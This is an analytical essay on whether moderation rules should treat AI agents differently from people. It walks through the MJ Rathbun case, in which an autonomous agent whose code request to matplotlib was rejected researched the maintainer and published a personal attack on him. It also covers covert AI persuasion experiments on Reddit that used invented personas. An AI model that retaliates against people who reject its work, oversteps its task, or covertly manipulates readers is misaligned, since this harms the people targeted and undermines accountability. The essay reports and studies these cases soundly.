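# Should content moderation rules differ when the speaker is an AI agent?

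## AI agents as speakers, and the kinds of rule at issue

Through content moderation, online services decide what their users may post, how widely a post travels, and what happens to accounts that break the rules. Companies and lawmakers wrote most of those rules with people in mind. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts through tools or accounts without a person approving each act. Since early 2026, such agents have posted, argued and published on sites built for people. Whether the same rules should apply to them depends on the kind of rule, which can concern the words themselves, the behaviour of the account, the identity behind it, the penalty for a breach, or who pays for the harm.

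### The matplotlib incident

In the second week of February 2026, an agent under the name MJ Rathbun proposed a small change to matplotlib, a free charting library for the programming language Python. The change replaced one array operation with a faster one in three places, and the agent measured a 36% speed-up. Scott Shambaugh, one of the volunteers who maintain the library, closed the request. His four-part account, The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), calls this routine, because the maintainers want a human behind any new code who can show that they understand it. The task was also a "good first issue", a job that maintainers set aside for beginners. Shambaugh had spent longer writing it up than the fix would have taken, so that a new programmer could learn from it.

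The agent then published a blog post of about 1,100 words, "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story", which attributed the refusal to insecurity and prejudice and accused Shambaugh of guarding "his little fiefdom". A second post from the same day, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), lists the steps the agent took. It searched Shambaugh's record of accepted changes, found a 25% speed-up among them, used the comparison to accuse him of hypocrisy, published the piece, and linked to it from the closed request. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the comment on that request, which read "Judge the code, not the coder."

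An apology followed within a day or so, also under the agent's name. The Register's *AI bot seemingly shames developer for rejected pull request* (2026) found the attack gone from the blog but could not establish whether the agent, its operator or the host had removed it. Shambaugh later wrote as though it had stayed up after the apology, so the removal itself is uncertain. After further discussion, the maintainers decided that the gain from the code was too fragile and machine-specific to be worthwhile, so they would not have merged it from anyone.

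To find out whether a person had ordered the attack, Shambaugh asked his readers for forensic help and used a method one of them sent to assemble the account's activity on GitHub, the site that hosts matplotlib's code. He reported on The Shamblog that the account worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from a Tuesday evening to a Friday morning, and that the attack appeared eight hours in. No person keeps up that pace for 59 hours, but the attack took only an hour or two, so the record is weaker evidence about that post than about the account as a whole. Shambaugh has since put the point more carefully, saying in the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* that someone could have steered the agent for part of the time, though clearly not for all of it.

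Six days after the attack, the operator came forward anonymously. The statement, which Shambaugh reprinted on The Shamblog, describes a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The operator had told the agent to look for projects, fix bugs, answer comments and blog about the work, and after that sent it little more than replies of five to ten words. When the agent reported a comment on its code, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it in advance, and recalled correcting the agent only once afterwards, with "you should act more professional". The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes the operator's apology, which was conditional on the experiment having harmed Shambaugh. The operator gave no reason for leaving the agent running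 for the six days after the attack.

The agent's instruction file came with the statement. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that stores an agent's personality in a plain-text file named SOUL.md, which both the operator and the agent can edit. Rathbun's copy began by describing the agent as a "scientific programming God". The instructions that followed were to have strong opinions, call things out, "Don't stand down", "Don't let humans or AI bully or intimidate you" and "Champion Free Speech". The section headed "The Only Real Rule" consisted of a ban on being an asshole and on leaking private matters, followed by "Everything else is fair game." The file contains no order to attack anyone and nothing like a jailbreak, a contorted prompt used to get a model past its safeguards. Shambaugh was struck mainly by how ordinary the file was.

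He judged it 75% likely that the agent wrote and published the piece without instruction or review, 20% likely that the operator ordered or approved it, and 5% likely that there was no agent, only a person posing as one. By his own estimate, then, there was a one in four chance that a person chose to attack him. He favoured the first explanation because of the speed and breadth of the research, the invented details, and a prose style quite unlike the operator's, even in the shape of the apostrophes. Within that 75%, he left open whether the operator wrote a combative file or the agent edited a milder one to make it combative. The case for this explanation is weakened because nobody can verify the operator's story, the only activity logs come from GitHub, and the operator could have sent the agent messages at any point in the 59 hours. Willison thought the behaviour was plausible for an OpenClaw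 agent but also "trivial" for an operator to prompt.

### The parties

An operator is the person or organisation that sets an agent running, gives it its instructions and can stop it. Rathbun's operator did all three and remains anonymous. The agent confused matters by writing in one comment that it had deployed itself, and *Incident 1373* in the AI Incident Database, a public register of harms involving AI, lists both an unknown person and MJ Rathbun as deployers. Listing the agent is a mistake, because software that edits its own instructions still depends on a machine and accounts that somebody set up.

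The developer is the company or group that made the AI model or the agent software. Rathbun had several developers. According to *ASTELD* (2026), a paper that classifies autonomous agents, the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger began OpenClaw in November 2025 as a weekend project that let people run their computers by sending messages from their phones. Other companies made the models that produced the text, and the operator switched among them, so no single company saw everything the agent was doing. Shambaugh pointed out in his first post that OpenClaw is free software already on hundreds of thousands of personal computers, and that no central actor can switch those agents off.

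A platform is a service that hosts what others post, such as a social network, a code host or a wiki. GitHub hosted the account, the code request and the blog. Matplotlib, a project on GitHub, had its own rules in addition to GitHub's, and the rule the agent ran into was matplotlib's.

Shambaugh, the target, was unusually well prepared. He knew what OpenClaw was, had already removed his personal details from data brokers, and could spend hours that same day on a reply. The audience was less well prepared to judge the agent's claims. By Shambaugh's informal count, about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly where someone had linked directly to its blog and readers had not seen his reply or the full thread. That is a rough tally by an interested party, but the pattern makes sense because checking the claims took far more work than believing them. Shambaugh also worried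 that an AI system screening job applications might find the post and treat it as fact.

### Four cases that look alike

Readers usually cannot tell how a fluent online post was produced. It could have been produced in at least four ways, and moderation rules written for one work poorly for the others.

In the most familiar case, a person decides to publish AI-generated text, images, audio or video. Matplotlib's *Contributing guide* covers this case when it tells contributors who use generative AI to understand their changes fully and be able to explain them. In another example, the news site Ars Technica ran a story about the Rathbun affair with quotations from Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up. The site retracted the article, and the reporter apologised and took responsibility. Shambaugh contrasted this episode with the Rathbun affair to point out that readers knew whom to blame for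 the article.

A scripted bot follows steps a programmer fixed in advance, such as posting the river level every hour or repeating an insult under everything one user writes. Scripts can do a lot of damage through volume. People have long used them for harassment, as Matias (2026) noted in a November post asking whether anyone was collecting cases of agents used the same way. But a script posts only what somebody wrote or templated, so its author can foresee the output. If the statement is true, Rathbun's operator could not have predicted who the agent would write about or what it would say, though the operator could perhaps have expected some kind of quarrel from that file.

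Other agents work through their user's own accounts. The clearest example is OpenAI's Dots, which went on sale in September 2026. Each has its own computer in the cloud, runs around the clock and can connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese version of the launch page. Meta sells Muse, which TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) presents as a direct competitor. When such an agent sends a message from its user's account, the message arrives under the user's name, so the recipient knows which human to hold responsible but may not know that a machine wrote it.

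How far such a product counts as an agent depends on its settings. In one example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, the assistant detects that a television has dropped in price and starts a refund request "once you approve". If a person approves each message before it is sent, the speech is close to that of someone posting AI-generated text. The same software on the same account is an agent in the full sense if it sends messages without that approval.

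Rathbun is an agent with its own account, which reverses the recipient's position. Shambaugh knew almost at once that he was dealing with a machine but had no way to find the human behind it. Such accounts can also multiply easily. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026) cites security researchers who calculated that Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in early 2026, had about 88 agents for each of roughly 17,000 human owners. One researcher showed that a single agent could register hundreds of thousands of accounts because Moltbook did not limit the rate of registration. People also pose as agents, and Shambaugh mentions an early estimate from Tsinghua University that they accounted for 54% of the activity on Moltbook.

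*Regulating the Machine Contributor* (Manita and Amari, 2026), which compares AI policies at six open-source organisations, sorts contributions differently, by the degree of human involvement: a person working with AI help, a person submitting what an AI produced, an agent whose final submission a person approves, and an agent that submits on its own. Manita and Amari think the most common source of error in such policies is treating these cases as the same. Their scale suits a project deciding whose code to review. For moderation, it also matters whose account carries the speech, because the account is what a platform can see and punish.

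### Moderation tools, private rules and law

A platform can respond to a post in a few ways. It can remove the post, demote it in feeds and search results so that fewer people see it, or label it, for instance as AI-generated or disputed. It can also limit how often the account may post, suspend it or ban it permanently. Smaller communities use the same tools. Matplotlib closed Rathbun's request, and Manita and Amari record that its policy provides for banning autonomous agents and reporting them to GitHub. All of these measures act on a post or an account, so they don't stop an operator who is willing to open another account.

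Such rules are private. Users accept them as a condition of using the service, and the owner may, within the law, forbid things that no statute forbids, such as rudeness, advertising or off-topic posts. The owner also decides whether a user has broken a rule, often in minutes and without a hearing, and the worst penalty is exclusion. Law comes from legislatures and courts and binds everyone in its territory, including the platform. Enforcing it is slower and requires proof, but a court can order someone to pay damages, which a moderator cannot do. Defamation law, for example, generally lets a person sue over a false statement of fact that injures their reputation. Much of what the agent wrote about Shambaugh was speculation about his motives. A moderator could quickly remove that as a personal attack, but a court might well regard it as opinion.

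Government and private rules are easily confused. Rathbun's instruction file included an instruction to support the First Amendment, but that clause of the United States Constitution protects free speech from the government, not from volunteers who decline a code change. Private rules can also be stricter than government ones. LLVM, a large open-source project for building programming tools, requires contributors to be able to answer questions about their work during review. Manita and Amari judge this stricter than the human oversight that the European Union's AI Act requires for high-risk systems.

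### Five kinds of rule

People who argue over "different rules for AI" often have different kinds of rule in mind. It is consistent to want agents treated differently from people in one respect and exactly like them in another.

Content rules govern what may be said, such as bans on threats, harassment and publishing home addresses. Shambaugh wanted no special version for agents. In his reply on the closed request, which The Register quoted, he held the agent to the code of conduct that binds "all contributors". Someone else could want content rules that differ for agents. A patients' forum, for example, might bar agents from posting "I took this drug and it helped me", which is testimony when a patient writes it but cannot be true of an agent. The forum might still let agents post as often as members do, under any name they like, so long as they stick to summarising research.

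Conduct rules deal with how an account behaves whatever it says, for instance how fast it posts or whether it acts in concert with other accounts. Complaints about agents' conduct would naturally come from people with too much to read. The project behind the programming tool curl ended its paid scheme for reporting security flaws in early 2026, after low-quality AI-generated reports swamped it. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, told The Register that he thought people were forwarding AI output and that agents were probably not to blame. A maintainer in that position might change only the conduct rules for agents, capping them at two submissions a week but judging each submission by the same standard as anyone else's.

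An identity rule sets out what an account must reveal or prove about who or what runs it. It might require disclosure, which means telling people that they are dealing with an AI system or reading its output, or it might require the operator to register a name with the platform. Shambaugh mostly proposes rules of this kind. On The Shamblog he called for AI identification, a way to trace an agent to its owner, and platform enforcement of both, while leaving the code of conduct unchanged. The agent argued in its posts that contributions should be judged on merit and that the contributor's identity should not matter. That principle has some appeal for judging code, but it is much less convincing for an attack on a named person, where readers have good reason to ask who is speaking and whether anyone will take responsibility for it.

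It is reasonable to want one harassment rule for everyone but a different response when an agent breaks it. A warning or a week's suspension assumes someone who will remember it and mind. An operator can turn an agent off, and Rathbun's account went quiet after Shambaugh asked for that. One of Rathbun's comments wrongly argued that an operator can only add a note to the prompt, whereas a boss can discipline or dismiss a subordinate. Shambaugh also asked GitHub not to delete the account, so that a public record of the affair would survive. A platform might go further and, at the first serious breach, freeze an agent's account with its history intact and act against every other account the same operator runs, which few people would accept as the standard penalty for a person's first angry post.

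Liability rules determine who must answer, and usually pay, for harm that has already happened. Platforms settle part of this in their terms. GitHub, for example, lets people set up a "machine account" if the account holder takes responsibility for what it does. The rest is a matter for law. Someone's position on the other four kinds of rule does not determine their position on liability. A software project could welcome agents on equal terms, with no labels, caps or special penalties, and still insist that the operator pay for any damage the agent causes, even if the operator did not foresee it.

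Shambaugh has argued that it hardly matters how the attack on him came to be written, since personal smears are now easy to produce and hard to trace either way. He is right about content rules, because the post breaks a rule against personal attacks whether or not a person ordered it. But the difference matters for liability, because the law commonly treats intent and carelessness differently. An operator who ordered the attack meant to do harm, whereas one who wrote a belligerent instruction file and stopped paying attention was at most careless. The SymPy project, which received a request from the same agent that week, found that its AI policy did not cover the second situation. The policy relied on there being a responsible human behind every contribution, but as someone wrote on the project's mailing list, "in the agent case no human will be held accountable".

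Liability also depends on knowing who the operator is. Shambaugh granted in his first post that, in theory, whoever deployed an agent is responsible for it. In practice, anyone could run OpenClaw on a home computer without identifying themselves, and joining Moltbook required only an unverified account on the social network X. A rule that makes the operator pay does little for a victim who cannot find the operator, unless a court can compel someone to reveal the operator's name.

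## The argument for one set of content rules

Scott Shambaugh assumed that people and agents can share one set of content rules when he held MJ Rathbun to the code of conduct that binds every matplotlib contributor. Fisher, Howard and Kira (2024) argue for that view at length in *Moderating Synthetic Content*. They write mostly about people who post AI-generated content. They discuss automated accounts, which they call bots, only near the end, where their argument is weaker.

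The argument is that platforms are justified in removing a post because of the harm it does or risks, and that this harm does not depend on the technology behind the post, so content rules should ignore the technology. One example adapts an answer that Google's AI search summaries gave in 2024, which advised people to eat a small rock every day. One user might write that sentence unaided, to mislead people or as a joke, while another copies it from a chatbot. Readers who don't know which is which see the same words and are equally likely to believe them. A moderator would have no good reason to remove one post and leave the other up.

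Fisher and colleagues apply the same reasoning to fake audio of a politician discussing electoral fraud, to sexual deepfakes, and to a fabricated war image in which the explosions form a Star of David. Platforms already have rules on election misinformation, intimate images posted without consent, and hate speech. A moderator can apply those rules to a file without finding out how somebody made it.

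### Bans, special policies and labels

Fisher and colleagues oppose banning AI-generated content, partly because platforms cannot reliably detect it and some AI companies will not add the watermarks that would make detection easier. They would oppose a ban even with perfect detection, because people use AI tools to express themselves and audiences benefit from the results. A clear summary of a legal document, for example, helps a voter whether a person or an AI wrote it. They concede that a ban might be justified if a large enough share of AI-generated content were harmful, but in 2024 they thought it was too early to conclude that. Their judgement depends on that share, so it could change as agents post more.

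Supporters of a single set of rules object that special policies for AI content treat equally harmful posts differently. Meta's original rule on manipulated media covered only AI-made videos that showed people saying things they hadn't said, so it missed faked actions, still images and audio. X said it would lean towards removing borderline posts if they included misleading media. Most of these policies also dealt only with deception, but a sexual deepfake humiliates its target even when everyone knows it is fake. To cover every kind of harm, an AI policy would have to repeat all of the platform's existing rules, so the platform might as well apply those rules directly.

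Supporters of a single set of rules favor labels but don't think they are enough. Someone reading an essay that disputes human-caused climate change has good reason to want to know whether an oil lobbyist, a climatologist or a chatbot wrote it. But people who mean to deceive won't label their posts, and a labelled post can still do harm, so a platform needs content rules as well.

Meta has since moved closer to this position. Its *Community Standards* apply to "all types of content, including AI-generated content", and its current labels for deceptive footage cover any digital fake. In March 2026 the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, recommended a separate standard for AI-generated content in *Board Calls for New Rules on Deceptive AI During Conflicts*. The case concerned an AI-made video of destruction in the Israeli city of Haifa that drew more than 700,000 views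 during the Israel-Iran war of June 2025. Meta declined the recommendation in May, according to the Board's co-chair, Mansour, in *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content*.

The disagreement is smaller than it seems. The Board wanted the new standard to cover labels, self-disclosure and records of where a file came from, which are all forms of disclosure. It accepted that the Haifa video did not meet the threshold for removal, and it held that being misleading is not by itself a legitimate reason to restrict AI output. Some members went further and wanted Meta to demote posts that carry its strongest AI label. If Meta did that but did not demote an equally deceptive clip from an old film, it would make the kind of distinction that Fisher and colleagues call arbitrary.

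### How far the premises hold

Many content rules, such as a chess forum's ban on off-topic posts, have little to do with harm. More importantly, Fisher and colleagues do not think harm is enough to justify removal. They want their argument to work even if large platforms owe their users some freedom of speech, in which case a platform should target only wrongful harm, meaning harm the speaker had a duty not to cause. In their example, someone sensibly condemns a former president for trying to steal an election, and an unhinged listener then tries to kill the former president. The speech contributed to the attack, but the speaker did nothing wrong, so the post should stay up.

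If wrongdoing matters in moderation, so does who is speaking. Fisher and colleagues argue that bots have no right to free speech and no more moral duties than sharks or hurricanes. A platform deciding whether to remove a bot's post therefore only has to weigh the audience's interest in seeing it against the interests of the people it would hurt, which makes removal easier to justify. Removal often enforces a human duty as well, because whoever sets up a bot account ought to monitor it.

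This reasoning supports a stricter standard for agents, at least in borderline cases, yet the final recommendation is to apply the same rules to everyone. The best way to reconcile the two is to treat the single standard as practical policy. Moderators often can't tell whether a person or an agent wrote a post, and a stricter standard for declared agents would give operators a reason not to declare them. This is a good argument, but it would weaken if platforms got better at identifying agents.

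They remark in passing that a bot cannot engage in counter-speech, which means answering hateful speech, often by quoting it. That is too strict by their own premise that moderators should look at a post's effect on readers. An agent that quotes a false claim about immigrants and corrects it with census figures helps readers as much as a person who posts the same thing. If a platform exempts counter-speech from its hate speech rule, the exemption should cover both agents and people.

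The premise that harm does not depend on the technology needs qualifying when readers know what technology was used. People may take a fake recording of a politician as satire if it carries an AI label. A label on text could make readers believe a claim less, or more if they trust chatbots. Fisher and colleagues reply that a rule against misleading posts already accounts for how readers will understand them, so a label can change whether a post breaks the rule even if the rule stays the same.

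Brown (2026), in *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence*, says the neutral view "seems right" but questions the comparison Fisher and her co-authors make between a realistic deepfake and an equally realistic fake made by other means. Until recently, hardly anyone could make the second kind. A user who wanted people to believe that Donald Trump had kowtowed to Xi Jinping could once only say so, but can now post convincing footage. Brown thinks the fair comparison is with what users could produce before generative AI. He therefore finds it unsurprising that platforms are writing new rules, such as a requirement to label realistic fakes.

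Brown is discussing people who post AI output, but the point also applies to agents. Someone annoyed that a project had closed their code request might once have left a rude comment, but few would have researched and published an attack like MJ Rathbun's within hours. A platform may tolerate long personal attacks on volunteers partly because they used to be rare. Still, this shows only that the old rules may be out of date, and new ones could apply to everyone. For example, a project could ban published dossiers on its volunteers without mentioning AI. The volume and persuasiveness of agents' output raise further problems, though mostly for conduct rules.

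### Five posts, each made by a person and by an agent

*Moderating Synthetic Content* makes neutrality look easier than it is because none of its main examples is a statement about the person posting. Many posts describe what the writer has done or suffered, or which group the writer belongs to. The same words can be true from one writer and false from another, so one rule can lead to different results. In the five cases below, the agent posts from its own account, nobody approves the text, and the moderator knows the account belongs to an agent.

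Suppose a person and an AI agent each send a maintainer the message "Merge my code by Friday or I'll break your hands." Meta's *Violence and Incitement* policy defines threats by what the words express, such as a statement of intent or a call for violence against a target, so a moderator need not establish what the poster was thinking. Meta removes threats of serious injury against private individuals whether or not they are credible, so it would remove both messages. The agent can't carry out the threat itself, but the maintainer could reasonably fear its operator. Meta might treat the two messages differently if the maintainer were a public figure, because it removes threats of this severity against public figures only when they are credible.

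Criminal law is harder to carry over. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, a man had sent hundreds of Facebook messages, and Colorado convicted him of stalking without considering whether he understood them as threatening. In 2023 the US Supreme Court held that the state must prove some such understanding, though recklessness is enough (Willamette Law Online, *Counterman v. Colorado*, 2023). LegiSource's *U.S. Supreme Court Extends First Amendment Rights* (2024) explains that a speaker is reckless in making a threat if he is aware that others could take his words as threatening violence and says them anyway. The Court worried that a lower standard would deter people from lawful speech.

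A person who sends the message about broken hands almost certainly meets that test. If an agent sends it, the prosecutor has to find a human who was reckless. An operator who ordered the threat would meet the test, but an operator who never read it was not aware of how it would sound, so the same rule may leave nobody guilty.

Writers on the First Amendment disagree about whether AI output is protected speech. *AI speech is protected but not immune from liability*, from the Washington think tank AEI, regards chatbot output as generally protected, with true threats as one of the exceptions. *Intentionally Unintentional* (2025) argues that AI models have no communicative intent, so there is no speaker and no speech to protect. If that is right, there is less reason to require recklessness for an agent's threats, and a legislature might judge them by how a reasonable reader would take them.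 According to the Federalist Society's summary, Justice Barrett's dissent in *Counterman* says the law may already restrict nearly every other category of unprotected speech by an objective standard. The state would still need someone to punish, however, and it would be harsh to convict an operator over words the operator never saw.

The second post is a false claim of vaccine injury: "I had the HPV vaccine in March and I've been paralysed down one side ever since." YouTube's *Medical misinformation policy* bans claims that this vaccine causes chronic side effects such as paralysis, but YouTube may make exceptions for creators who "describe firsthand experiences from themselves or their family". The person's post might stay up under that exception even though it is a lie. YouTube can rarely check anyone's medical history, and removing every such story would also silence people whom a vaccine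 really had harmed. The agent's post should come down because an agent has no body and no family, so a moderator can tell that the claim is false without seeing a medical record.

Whether an agent can lie, or even assert anything, is debatable. Brown reports that the philosophers Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn argue that only speakers whom others can sanction make assertions, and that language models do not qualify because losing credibility is not bad for them. That argument does not qualify the post for the exception, because readers who miss the sign that the account is an agent's will take the post as testimony, and some may refuse a vaccine because of it. The exception should apply if the agent is using its user's account and the user really did fall ill and asked it to write about that, since the experience is then the user's own.

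Whether a reclaimed slur is acceptable depends even more directly on who is speaking. Members of a group sometimes call themselves by a slur that others have used against them, with pride or affection. Meta permits slurs that people use "self-referentially or in an empowering way", provided the intent is clear, but it often fails to recognise these uses. The Oversight Board's *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026) describes five posts that Meta removed and then restored after the Board raised them. In one, a user filming in Berlin applied an anti-gay slur to themselves and joked about shocking other Turkish speakers. An agent that said the same about itself would not belong to the group the slur targets, so it would have nothing to reclaim. The same rule would therefore allow the person's post and prohibit the agent's.

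Some permitted uses of a slur don't require the speaker to belong to the group it targets. Another of the five posts told the story of a 19th-century revolutionary from India's Dalit community and repeated a caste term that many Dalits have reclaimed. Meta's *Slurs in Positive Context* lists "highlighting historical realities and fostering understanding" as a permitted use. An AI agent's post telling the same history could also qualify.

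People can also disagree about whether a post should be reported even when they know who wrote it. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked 21 annotators whether a moderation system should report posts containing a slur aimed at their own community. Each annotator judged 100 posts, first supposing that the author belonged to the group and then supposing that the author did not. For two of the three slurs, annotators tended to want fewer reports when the author was a member, but they disagreed a great deal. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, they scored no higher than 0.33 on any question. The sample was small and the results were not statistically significant.

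Chance and colleagues also compared these judgements with Perspective API, an automated tool that scores text for attacks on identity. For the n-word, the tool's score differed from the share of annotators who wanted the text reported by an average of 0.14 when they assumed the author was an outsider, and 0.42 when they assumed the author was Black. The tool scores only the text, so it gives a Black user's post the same score as an identical post by an agent, and in this case ignoring who is speaking harms people more than agents.

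The fourth post is a product review: "I've used this blender every morning for a year and it still runs quietly." The review is useful if it comes from a person who owns the blender. In August 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published its *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024). Under the text attached to the FTC's *2025 Fake Review Warning Template* (2025), a business may not write, create or sell a review that materially misrepresents whether the reviewer exists, whether the reviewer used the product, or what the experience was like. If a seller's AI agent posts the blender review, it falsely claims at least that the reviewer used the product. NutraIngredients-USA's *FTC announces Final Rule banning fake reviews and testimonials* (2024) reports that the announcement gave AI-generated fake reviews as an example of reviews by someone who does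 not exist. But the provisions on reviews don't mention AI, and they apply equally to a copywriter who has never used the blender.

The rule binds only businesses that sell products or services, with penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. It does not cover a hobbyist who sells nothing but whose agent invents blender reviews, so a review site needs its own rule. When a business buys reviews, the rule applies only if the business knew or should have known that they were false, but the clause on writing or creating reviews has no such condition. A seller who told an agent to "get the word out" and ended up with reviews from invented customers might therefore dispute having created them.

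Agents can also write honest reviews. An agent that has sent 10,000 requests to a translation service could report that 2% failed. It has used the service, and if it also discloses that it is an agent, it misleads nobody. A site would do better to ban reviews of things the reviewer has not used than to ban reviews by agents.

The last post is an accurate political argument: "The council's budget cuts bus subsidies by a fifth and spends the savings on parking. It should restore them." Both versions stay up. Readers can check the figures against the budget and judge the reasoning without knowing anything about the writer. *The Disintegration of Free Speech* (2026) argues that the First Amendment covers AI-generated posts that bear on democratic self-government, partly because listeners have their own interest in receiving them.

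Fisher and colleagues think a platform has a weaker reason to host the agent's copy, since removing it infringes no speaker's rights. They also consider it reasonable for a platform to ban all bots, because people have an interest in dealing with other people. Such a ban would remove the post about buses, but it would be a rule about who may hold an account, and the argument would be as good as before.

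If the agent's post began "As a bus driver", it would be false testimony, like the vaccine story. But an operator could leave those words out and have three hundred accounts post the same accurate argument, each phrased differently. Every post would pass the content rules, yet readers would overestimate how many residents care about the buses.

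## How agents differ from human speakers

The three hundred accounts arguing for bus subsidies break no content rule, so an objection to them has to rest on how they behave or on who runs them. A platform can write a conduct-based rule, which applies to anyone who does a particular thing, such as posting more than 200 times a day, or a speaker-based rule, which applies to an account because an agent runs it. Conduct-based rules are easier to enforce, because a moderator can count posts without knowing what wrote them, and an operator gains nothing by passing an agent off as a person. But they restrict people who do the same thing for good reasons. A speaker-based rule is worth the extra enforcement effort if the behaviour does more harm when agents do it, or if a limit tight enough to restrain agents would hinder people.

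Four differences might justify special rules: agents can write more than people, they may persuade better, they can coordinate more easily, and punishing them may be pointless.

### Volume

Agents write faster than people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) timed AI models and champion debaters in text conversations. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, whereas the models answered in under a second, with replies averaging 294 words.

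Text that takes little effort to produce can burden people who have to read whatever they receive, as it has in US federal courts. MIT Technology Review's *How courts are coping with a flood of AI generated lawsuits* (2026) cites a study of 4.5 million federal civil cases. People without lawyers brought 11% of lawsuits in 2022 and 16.8% in 2025, and the number of filings within those cases more than doubled from its level before 2023. The trend can't prove that AI was the cause, but Judge Braswell blames AI, partly because she recognises its prose and sometimes finds invented cases and quotations. The litigants are people using AI tools, and Daniel Stenberg believed the same of those who swamped curl with bad security reports, so a rule for agents would not have helped in either case.

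A large social network could apply the same posting limit to people and agents without restricting many people. Hardly anyone writes 200 comments a day, so a cap at that level would limit an agent to about what a very active person might post. An operator could easily get around the cap by opening thirty accounts and posting 199 comments from each. To prevent that, the platform would have to apply the cap to all of an operator's accounts combined, and it faces the same problem with a person who keeps thirty accounts.

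The case for a separate limit on agents is stronger where readers' time is short. A volunteer who reviews code in the evenings can handle a keen newcomer who sends five requests a week, but not fifty agents that send five each. A shared limit strict enough to make the agents manageable would drive the newcomer away, so it makes sense to cap only the agents. But this works only for agents that the project can recognise.

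### Persuasive power

In November 2024, researchers at the University of Zurich began posting AI-written arguments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with nearly 4 million users. Users post opinions for others to challenge and award a "delta" to comments that change their minds. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team's abstract, describes three versions of the experiment. In one, the models saw only the post. In another, they also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which a separate model had guessed from the person's last 100 posts and comments. For the third, the team trained a model on comments that had earned deltas. The software wrote 16 candidate replies to each post, ran a knockout tournament with a model as judge, and published the winner after a random delay of at least ten minutes.

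By March 2025 the accounts had replied to 1,061 posts, and the team kept the 478 that had not since been deleted. Personalised replies earned deltas 18% of the time, generic ones 17%, and those in the forum's own style 9%, compared with about 3% for people replying directly to a post. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports 137 deltas from 1,783 comments overall, or one for every 13 comments. That rate is lower than the abstract's main results, though the abstract leaves out the deleted posts.

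Nobody on the forum had agreed to take part. Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users* reported that the AI accounts posed as, among others, a domestic violence counsellor and a male rape victim who played down his trauma, and that Reddit threatened to sue. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reported that the university stood by its approval of the study, but that the principal investigator received a warning.

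The comparison with the 3% baseline favours the AI, because it posted the best of 16 attempts while the human figure includes every hasty reply. Even against individual users who had posted at least 30 comments in a year, the personalised replies ranked in the 99th percentile. The abstract gives no separate rate for replies that relied on an invented life story, so some of the success may have come from false testimony, which a platform can prohibit whether a human or an AI posts it. A researcher also reviewed every comment before it was posted, so these accounts were not strictly AI agents, though a less scrupulous operator could have skipped the review.

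Hackenburg and colleagues made a fairer comparison in four preregistered experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person, and rated it again. The AI moved opinion 8.2 points further than ordinary members of the public did and 4.6 points further than elite debaters, who included four world champions and had about eight hours of paid preparation. In a later experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for talking to professional fundraisers.

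The second experiment helps explain the advantage. The debaters spent eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have said in their place, and the AI still beat them by 4.1 points. Hackenburg and colleagues then restricted the AI to replies of about 51 words after pauses of about 92 seconds, and its advantage disappeared. The restricted AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the conditions, persuasion rose with the number of claims, which predicted it better than the number of accurate claims did.

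These results show what happens once someone is in a conversation about the issue, but not how often such conversations occur. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, measured both. They built a chatbot, gave people four weeks to get used to it, and randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups for eight more weeks. One group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of those groups finished with a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

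A chatbot that covertly argued about basic income for eight weeks moved users' attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation moved them by 0.36. These effects correspond to shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points in votes on a hypothetical proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, and the 1-point shift is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Stubborn participants can't explain the weak result, because the open conversation worked so well on people from the same pool. The covert chatbot had few opportunities to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and conversation starters to create more opportunities. Those it did reach moved by only an estimated 0.068 standard deviations, probably because a passing mention is much weaker than a sustained argument.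 Users also rated the covert chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

Studies like those of Hackenburg and colleagues are weak evidence of how far AI will shift opinion across a whole population, because participants are paid to sit through a conversation that lasts 14 minutes on average. The effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, a 12.9-point shift had shrunk to 1.9 points.

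Velez and colleagues' findings apply less directly to agents that post in public. An assistant has to wait for its user to mention money or work, but an agent on a forum can look for threads where people are arguing about basic income. The Zurich accounts had an even easier task, because everyone they answered had asked for counterarguments. Most political threads probably fall between conversations with an assistant and the threads the Zurich accounts answered. Velez and colleagues also tested a single issue with deliberately restrained instructions, so a more determined company might achieve more, though at greater risk of detection.

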